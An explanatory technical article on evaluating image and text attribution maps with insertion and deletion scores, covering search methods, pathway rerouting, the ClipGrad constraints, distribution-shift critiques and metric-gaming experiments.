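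Much of this quality came from the initial map. When the search used a plain 10 by 10 grid instead, insertion was 0.616 and deletion 0.102, both worse than HSIC-Attribution without search. Finer grids improved deletion but worsened insertion. A good initial map also saves time, because ranking 25 regions requires comparing only 325 sets.

### Beam search

A greedy search keeps one partial ranking and cannot undo earlier choices. Beam search keeps the best B partial rankings, extends each one with every remaining item, and again keeps the best B, so greedy search is beam search with B = 1.

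In the toy image, with insertion as the objective, B = 3 is enough to find the best ranking. After one step, the search keeps pixel 3, pixel 4 and one pixel of the pair, even though that last pixel scores 0. After the next step, the completed pair has the highest total. With B = 1, the search ends with the ranking 3, 4, 1, 2.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) ran beam search on a sentiment classifier. The search objective was the difference between the average drop in output as the most important words are removed, which corresponds to deletion, and the average drop that remains as those words are restored, which corresponds to insertion. Both measures are sums over the steps of a ranking, so the search can score a partial ranking.

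Sentences averaged 19 words, and 19 words can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways. The best existing method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered sentences.

| Method | Difference (higher is better) | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, B = 1 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Beam search, B = 100 | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |

Most of the improvement over LIME came from the greedy version. The combined objective, insertion minus deletion, may help explain why it did so well. In the toy image, greedy search on insertion alone starts with pixel 3. With the combined objective, it starts with pixel 1, then adds pixel 2, and finds the best ranking without a wider beam.

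Zhou and Shah also provide software for images, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ranking 196 patches with B = 100 would take close to two million runs, not counting the second score. For measures that cannot score a partial ranking, they suggest simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a complete order and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local optimum.

### When the best order is known

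Some classifiers need no search because a formula gives the best order. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, split a model's output into contributions from groups of inputs. The contribution Δ_u of a group u is the part of the output that appears only when the whole group is present. Applied to the insertion score, their result is

insertion score = φ(R) + (1/N) · Σ_u (N − last(u) + 1) · Δ_u

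where last(u) is the rank of the group's lowest-ranked pixel, and the sum covers every non-empty group. A contribution starts to count only when the last member of its group arrives.

The toy image has three contributions: 0.7 for the pair, 0.2 for pixel 3 and 0.1 for pixel 4. In the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, the pair is complete from the second mask on, so the score is (3·0.7 + 2·0.2 + 1·0.1)/4 = 0.65. In the greedy ranking 3, 4, 1, 2, the pair counts only once, so the score is (0.7 + 4·0.2 + 3·0.1)/4 = 0.45. This is worse than chance, since a random order scores 0.479 on average here.

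If a model's output is a sum of separate pixel contributions, the best order runs from the largest contribution to the smallest. Hama and colleagues show that this order is still best when the output is an increasing function of such a sum, as in logistic regression. For every k, the top k pixels have the largest sum of any k pixels, so they also give the largest output. If the function is also differentiable, integrated gradients finds the best order without trying any others.

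Image classifiers rarely meet this condition. With three or more classes, even a linear classifier's softmax probability depends on several sums, one for each class, so only its logit meets the condition. Deep networks also combine pixels in ways that no single sum can represent.

A common alternative is to sort by Shapley values, which divide each group's contribution equally among its members. In the toy image, these are 0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives the best order for insertion but not for deletion. Hama et al. show that Shapley order can fail for insertion too. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and 1 individually, and the first two overlap, which adds a joint contribution of −1.5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting them in the order 1, 2, 3 gives scores that total 11, but the order 1, 3, 2 gives 11.5 because it postpones the overlap. No such counterexample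 exists with two inputs.

### AHA, MDA and a method that optimises neither score

Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA and MDA on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, explaining the class ViT-B/16 predicted. They averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred references. The most informative competitor is Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), which doesn't optimise either score. It runs the classifier on many subsets of patches and adds up the subsets, weighting each by the class probability it produces.

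| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.122 | 0.547 |
| MDA | 0.611 | 0.156 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

Unrefined AHA matches MDA on insertion in about a thousandth of the time, but TIS scores better than both. Refined AHA beats TIS on insertion, but by only 0.011. On ViT-B/32, refined AHA and TIS are nearly equal on insertion, at 0.608 and 0.609. AHA's advantage on deletion is clearer, at 0.126 against 0.170.

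How well MDA compares with other methods depends heavily on the test. It beat TIS on insertion by almost 0.1 on the 5,000 photographs from its own evaluation, but lost to TIS with the blurred reference in Schinagl's evaluation, scoring 0.656 against 0.688. Walker's group selected photographs that the classifier recognised with high confidence and blurred each one until the class probability fell below 1%. MDA starts its search from such an image, so its pixel ranking may not carry over to a different blur. AHA did better than MDA even under MDA's own protocol, scoring 0.862 for insertion and 0.147 for deletion.

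AHA also doesn't always beat other methods on the scores it optimises. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, its insertion score was 0.591, or 0.608 after refinement, compared with 0.627 for the much simpler Grad-CAM. Its deletion score was far better, at 0.174 against 0.275. The loss weights the two scores equally, so AHA can accept a worse insertion score in exchange for a larger gain in deletion. Schinagl's group reports no run with different weights.

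Training AHA for ViT-B/16 takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards, and every new classifier needs its own training run unless a network trained for another classifier is good enough. The group calculates that AHA becomes faster overall than MDA after about 1,200 maps and faster than TIS after about 14,000. These figures are based on elapsed time, and counting the time of all four cards would raise them roughly fourfold. For a few hundred photographs, MDA or TIS would still take less computing.

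## What a high optimised score shows about the classifier

An insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's output recovers as the top-ranked pixels return to the image. Because the score depends only on the output, it would be the same whether the classifier recovered its prediction using the internal features that supported it on the original photograph or using quite different ones. Zhang and Mcmillan call the second case pathway rerouting, and they tested for it in their own optimiser, EQO, which builds a ranking from nested masks. A ranking that works by rerouting controls the output but doesn't explain why the original photograph got its label.

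### High insertion scores from bad maps

Without any constraint on the network's internal activations, EQO had the best insertion scores in the ImageNet comparison, at 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50. Grad-CAM, which doesn't optimise the score, had 0.453 and 0.563.

EQO's maps broke into scattered pieces, and its deletion scores were weak. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, its insertion score was much higher than Grad-CAM's (0.791 against 0.588), but its deletion score was worse (0.279 against 0.229, where lower is better).

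The clearest warning came from the black-image test, which Zhang and Mcmillan adapted from FGVis. The optimiser made the classifier predict between 92.8% (AlexNet) and 100% (ConvNeXt-Tiny) of the 999 classes they requested, even though EQO has one mask value per pixel and so could only draw in shades between black and the mean colour.

An optimiser that can produce almost any class from a black image could do the same on a photograph. But a photograph also contains real evidence, which may be easier to use. Finding out whether rerouting happens in photographs requires looking inside the network.

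### Removing the features behind the original prediction

Zhang and Mcmillan measure rerouting with a ratio, ρ, which they compute separately for each photograph:

1. Run the classifier on the original photograph and record the probability of its top class.
2. In the last block of feature channels, try setting each channel to zero, and keep the one whose removal lowers that probability most at zero.
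3. Repeat until the probability is at most half its original value. The removed channels are the clean-support set, "clean" meaning the unaltered photograph.
4. Compute the map's insertion score with the network intact, then again with the clean-support set at zero throughout.

ρ = (insertion score without the clean-support set) / (insertion score with the intact network)

If the top-ranked pixels affect the score through the features that supported the original prediction, removing those features should cut the score sharply and ρ should be low. If the score stays high, it must come from other features. For a given photograph, the same channels are removed for every attribution method.

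The four-pixel image with the stripe detector shows the calculation:

φ = 0.7·x₁·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.1·x₄ + 0.8·max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 1)

We can treat each of the four terms as an internal feature. On the original image, the stripe feature is zero and the output is 1. Removing the pair feature, x₁·x₂, lowers the output to 0.3, so the clean-support set contains only that feature.

| Ranking | Intact outputs | Insertion | Outputs without the pair feature | Insertion | ρ |
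|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.65 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

The ranking that completes the stripes has the better insertion score, but more than half of that score remains without the feature that accounts for most of the original prediction.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, unconstrained EQO had a ρ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. The main comparison methods, including Grad-CAM, RISE and extremal perturbations, had values between about 0.36 and 0.46. Removing the same number of channels at random left every method's score almost unchanged, with ratios between 0.993 and 1.001 on VGG16, so the drop comes from which channels are missing rather than how many.

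The gap also appears at other depths. Zhang and Mcmillan repeated the test on 1,000 photographs at three layers of VGG16, removing channels until the class probability fell to 75%, 50% or 25% of its original value. EQO had by far the highest ratio in all nine combinations of layer and threshold. On 500 bird photographs from another dataset, EQO's ρ was 0.736 and Grad-CAM's was 0.482.

### Filtering the gradient with ClipGrad

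Zhang and Mcmillan's ClipGrad method filters the gradient inside the network during optimisation to prevent rerouting. Let h be a unit's activation on the original photograph, h̃ its activation on the blended image, and γ the derivative of the insertion loss with respect to h̃. Gradient descent pushes the activation up when γ is negative and down when γ is positive.

The value-matching rule, VM, sets γ to zero in two cases:

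- h̃ is above h, and γ would raise it further;
- h̃ is at or below h, and γ would lower it further.

The rule follows from adding a penalty on the distance between h̃ and h, weighted by how strongly the unit affects the loss:

penalty = |γ|·|h̃ − h|

If we treat the weight |γ| as a constant, the combined derivative is γ + |γ|·sign(h̃ − h). The two terms cancel when the loss would move the activation away from h, and add up to 2γ when it would move the activation back toward h. The factor of 2 only changes the learning rate.

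The other main rule, inactivated binary matching (IBM), applies only to units that were inactive on the original photograph (h ≤ 0) and blocks any update that would switch them on. If a unit had an activation of 0.5 on the original, VM blocks updates that push it above 0.5, whereas IBM doesn't limit it. For a unit that was at zero, such as the stripe detector, IBM blocks every increase, while VM blocks any further increase once the unit is active.

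Both rules change only the gradient, so an activation can still drift when the image changes for other reasons. On VGG16's last feature layer, the mean squared difference from the original activations was 3.619 without a constraint and 0.545 with VM. ClipGrad targets these activations directly, so part of this improvement follows from its design. ρ is the more independent check. VM lowered it from 0.793 to 0.360, and IBM lowered it to 0.423.

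The effect of the VM filter depends on which layers of VGG16 it covers. Covering every convolutional layer gave an insertion score of 0.512 and an activation difference of 0.545. Covering only the later layers made both worse, at 0.430 and 0.717. Covering only the first few layers raised the insertion score to 0.550 but also raised the activation difference to 0.610. This fits Zhang and Mcmillan's view that deviations start early and grow as they pass through the network.

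The rules also make the maps more coherent. On average, the largest connected patch held 76% of the top-ranked fifth of pixels with VM and 61% with IBM, compared with 2.4% without a constraint. When the researchers repeated the optimisation with different random reference colours, the top fifths of the VM maps overlapped by 91%.

### What the constraint costs

The table compares insertion scores within each test. A dash marks a combination that the reference experiment did not include.

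| Test | Unconstrained | IBM | VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet | 0.791 | 0.606 | 0.513 |
| VGG16, birds | 0.783 | 0.764 | 0.735 |
| VGG16, ImageNet, all-zero reference | 0.682 | – | 0.487 |
| VGG16, ImageNet, blurred reference | 0.888 | – | 0.628 |

VM lowers the score by between 0.19 and 0.28 on ImageNet but by only about 0.05 on the birds. With VM, the optimiser no longer beats Grad-CAM, which scored 0.588 on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.743 on the birds. IBM still scores slightly higher than Grad-CAM in both tests. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, therefore, most of the gain from unconstrained optimisation over an ordinary method disappears when the optimiser cannot switch on inactive features.

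Rerouting may not account for all of the lost score. A constraint can also make a good ranking harder to find, because the filter blocks some updates that would have led to it. These totals don't show how much of the loss is due to each cause.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported the opposite effect on VGG16, where the constrained optimiser had an insertion score of 0.656 and the unconstrained one 0.511. The current version doesn't explain the reversal, but the two versions used different references and losses, and either change could plausibly be responsible. The VGG16 ablations showed how much the area term alone can change insertion. The newer result has more evidence behind it, because the unconstrained optimiser scores higher on all the convolutional networks and with both references. Still, removing the constraint doesn't raise the insertion score in every setup.

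### How far to trust ρ

No value of ρ marks the point where rerouting begins. Grad-CAM's ratio is 0.388 on VGG16 and 0.553 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so a ratio that is ordinary on ConvNeXt-Tiny would stand out on VGG16. ρ is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods on one network.

A high ratio can also come from genuine evidence. In the toy image, the ranking 3, 4, 1, 2 never activates the stripe feature. Its insertion score is 0.45, or 0.275 without the pair feature, so its ρ is 0.61, higher than the striped ranking's 0.55. This ranking puts weak but genuine evidence first, and the clean-support set leaves that evidence in place because removal stops once the output has halved.

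Removing more channels reduces this problem. When Zhang and Mcmillan kept removing channels until the class probability fell to 25% of its original value, the other methods' ratios in VGG16's last feature layer dropped to between 0.21 and 0.28. EQO's ratio was still 0.73, so leftover support probably explains little of it.

A low ratio doesn't make a map good either, because the removal tests little if the map barely recovers the output. On VGG16, the plain gradient map had the lowest ρ, 0.339, despite a poor insertion score.

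ρ and the black-image test can disagree about the same method. Zhang and Mcmillan tried a variant called AVM, which stops activations from falling below their original values but lets them rise without limit. On VGG16, it produced 95.2% of the requested classes from a black image, yet its ρ on photographs was an unremarkable 0.424.

| Network | Unconstrained | AVM | IBM | VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
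| AlexNet | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 95.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% | 20.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These are success rates on the black image, so lower is better. The test measures what an optimiser can do when the image contains no evidence, while ρ measures what it did on a real photograph. When there is real evidence, using it may be easier for AVM than succeeding without it. AVM's results also vary so much between networks that a test on ResNet50 alone would not have revealed the problem.

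On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, ρ separates the methods poorly. Zhang and Mcmillan removed patch tokens, the internal vectors that represent patches of the image, instead of feature channels. The ratio was 0.453 for unconstrained EQO and 0.397 for VM, but it was 0.467 for AttnLRP, a propagation method for transformers that doesn't optimise the score. They therefore rely mainly on other evidence for the transformer, including how much the last attention layer's output changed. The mean squared difference from the original output was 0.260 for unconstrained EQO, 0.116 for VM, and between 0.175 and 0.193 for the other methods.

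Setting a network's most important channels to zero puts it in a state that no photograph produces, so its output may reflect how it responds to damage as well as which features it normally uses. Zhang and Mcmillan found that replacing a channel with its average value instead could inject a feature-like signal and push ρ above 1.

### Images unlike anything in training

Critics of insertion and deletion object that a photograph with half its pixels replaced by grey is unlike the training data, so a drop in output might come from the image being unfamiliar rather than from the missing information. Hooker and colleagues used this argument to justify a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops.

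Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (*EvalAttAI*, 2023) object that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand a particular classifier. If an image contains the same evidence twice, the retrained network can learn to use the copy that the original network did not use, and a correct map of the original network would then look wrong.

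Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question Hooker's argument. They say there is no ambiguity about why a single trained model's confidence fell, since replacing the features changed the prediction. Their own objection is that people expect a map to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on the random starting weights and on training settings, which nobody intends the map to describe.

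If no training image contains stripes, the data cannot determine the weight of 0.8 on the stripe detector, which may be left over from the random initialisation. Yet this weight affects the best insertion ranking, which begins with pixel 3 when the weight is 0.8 and with pixels 1 and 2 when it is 0. Two classifiers that agree on every natural image can therefore have different best maps.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked inputs from the beginning. In their text experiments, they added a masked copy of every training example, with the same label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to masked text. Nielsen's objection to retraining does not apply if people then use and explain that same model, but the method does not help someone who has to explain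 a classifier that has already been trained.

They do not object to optimisation itself. After training their models this way, they searched for the sets of words with the best scores, giving every search method the same computing budget. Only their own method, parallel local search, consistently beat random search. On one measure, it scored up to 17 points better than the second-best method.

Another option is to make the altered images less strange. ROAD, a metric by Rong and colleagues, fills each removed region with values interpolated from its surroundings, plus some noise, which makes the region's outline harder to detect. Nieradzik and colleagues argued in 2025 that distribution shift makes insertion and deletion rankings unreliable, and proposed changing pixels adversarially instead of removing them. Nielsen and colleagues criticised an earlier adversarial metric because an adversarial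 attack works on the whole image, so applying it only to the top-ranked pixels breaks up the attack.

Their own metric adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the photograph and measures how far accuracy falls. This avoids replacing pixels, but it favours the plain gradient, which is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output most. The plain gradient scored best of the attribution methods in their tests.

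Nielsen's group also complains that insertion and deletion give contradictory results and so may not measure faithfulness. The contradiction alone is weak evidence of this, because different rankings do better on each score even in the original toy image.

### Raising the score without changing the map

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how much a score can depend on behaviour that never occurs in normal use. They worked with text classifiers and two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are missing. Sufficiency, as they define it, is the change when only those words remain. Adding the two cancels the confidence on the full text and leaves

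(confidence with only the top words) − (confidence without the top words)

This is the difference between insertion and deletion at a single fraction, here the top 10% of words.

Text with most of its words missing is easy to tell from ordinary text. The researchers trained a second network to recognise whether an input was a full text, the top words alone, or a text without its top words. They then wrapped the original classifier in a program that uses this detector. The program passes a full text to the classifier, but returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted label for the top words alone and 0 for a text without them.

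On full texts, the wrapped model therefore makes the same predictions and gets the same explanations. Its scores on film reviews were very different.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the wrapper scored higher than every real method without it. Sufficiency improved much less, by about 0.05 on average, because the original model was already 85.8% confident when given only the top words.

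The experiment shows that a score can rise by 0.7 while the explanations stay the same. It does not show that published scores are inflated, because nobody builds a normal classifier the way Hsia and colleagues built theirs. They changed the model, whereas EQO leaves the model alone and changes the map. Both exploit the classifier's responses to inputs it would not normally receive.

### Masks that encode the answer

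Learned masks raise a further problem if the classifier is trained alongside them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train one network to select the important inputs and another to make a prediction from the selection. The first network can encode the label in its choice of inputs. In an extreme case, it could keep only a comma from every negative review and only a full stop from every positive one. The second network would learn to predict the label perfectly from the punctuation, although neither mark is evidence of the review's sentiment.

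To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Because the masks are random, EVAL-X cannot learn the selector's code during training. Hsia and colleagues nevertheless found simple encodings that get the best possible EVAL-X scores. Hase and colleagues also object that a separate evaluator may not reflect how the original model works.

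EQO and AHA (the network that predicts maps by soft sorting) both keep the classifier fixed. This makes encoding harder, because the classifier cannot learn a code during the optimisation. Encoding is still possible, because the classifier may already respond to the shape of a mask, for example by labelling any oval patch "balloon", and an optimiser can find such responses.

### Do the gains carry over to other measures?

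Optimising a score can be legitimate. If insertion and deletion capture part of what makes a map faithful, a method that improves them should also do better on measures it never trained on, but a method that merely exploits quirks of the score should lose its advantage on those measures. Schinagl and colleagues make this case for AHA with three further tests.

Their first test uses ROAD, which fills in removed pixels less conspicuously. The second uses MAS, a variant of insertion and deletion that depends on both the size and the order of the map's values. Both tests score maps for ViT-B/16 on the 5,000 photographs used to evaluate MDA, the greedy patch search. The third compares maps for ViT-B/32 with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. AHA ran without refinement. Higher scores are better in every column.

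| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 | 0.667 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.702 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.174 | 0.535 |

AHA is first or second in every column, so its maps do well on more than the scores it was trained on. But its lead over TIS, which optimises neither score, falls from 0.151 on insertion minus deletion to 0.012 on ROAD, and MDA goes from 0.059 ahead of TIS to 0.045 behind. The leads are not strictly comparable because the scales differ, but MDA's fall below TIS does not depend on the scale. Much of these methods' gain seems to be specific to how the original scores replace pixels.

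The large leads on MAS are weaker evidence than they look. MAS is still built on insertion and deletion, and Walker and Ewetz helped devise it and also developed MDA. MDA chooses the size of its map values as well as their order. Overlap with hand-drawn outlines is more independent evidence, but it measures whether a map finds the object, and a classifier may rely on the background. AHA's neat outlines may also come partly from DINOv3.

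In a fourth comparison, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the optimised methods do worse than TIS. The researchers multiplied each photograph by its map and measured how far the class probability fell. The average drop was 11.2% for TIS, 15.9% for AHA and 48.7% for MDA. Three refinement steps reduced AHA's drop to 12.5%. A small drop does not prove that a map is good, because a map close to 1 everywhere barely changes the photograph. But MDA's large drop shows that a ranking with high pixel-removal scores can still make a poor mask.

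In AHA's results across classifiers, a network trained to explain ViT-B/16 scored 0.683 on insertion minus deletion when Schinagl's group used it for ViT-B/32. That is only 5.5% below the 0.723 scored by a network trained for ViT-B/32. The group suggests that accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence in the object. This is plausible, but the result also means that a map can score well on a classifier that was not used to make it. Most of the score may reflect where the object is, with only the rest due to anything particular to that classifier.

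None of these tests examines the features inside the network. Zhang and Mcmillan's comparison of ρ includes neither AHA nor MDA, so it is unknown whether their scores stay high when the clean-support set is removed. AHA's coarse training regions limit fine patterns, but larger patterns could still redirect the classifier's output.

Schinagl's group also ran an experiment in which they knew part of the right answer. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained ViT-B/16 for one more pass over the altered collection. The retrained classifier recognised every photograph of sunglasses that contained a circle. AHA's explainer had been trained on the original classifier, without any circles, and its first maps highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Over five refinement steps on the retrained classifier, the maps shifted towards the circle.

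The researchers planted a white circle as a shortcut for the classifier, and optimising the map revealed it. This is better evidence than another removal score because they knew the shortcut was there. However, they show the result in example images and give no success rate. A white circle is also compact and conspicuous, so a shortcut spread thinly across the background would be a harder test.
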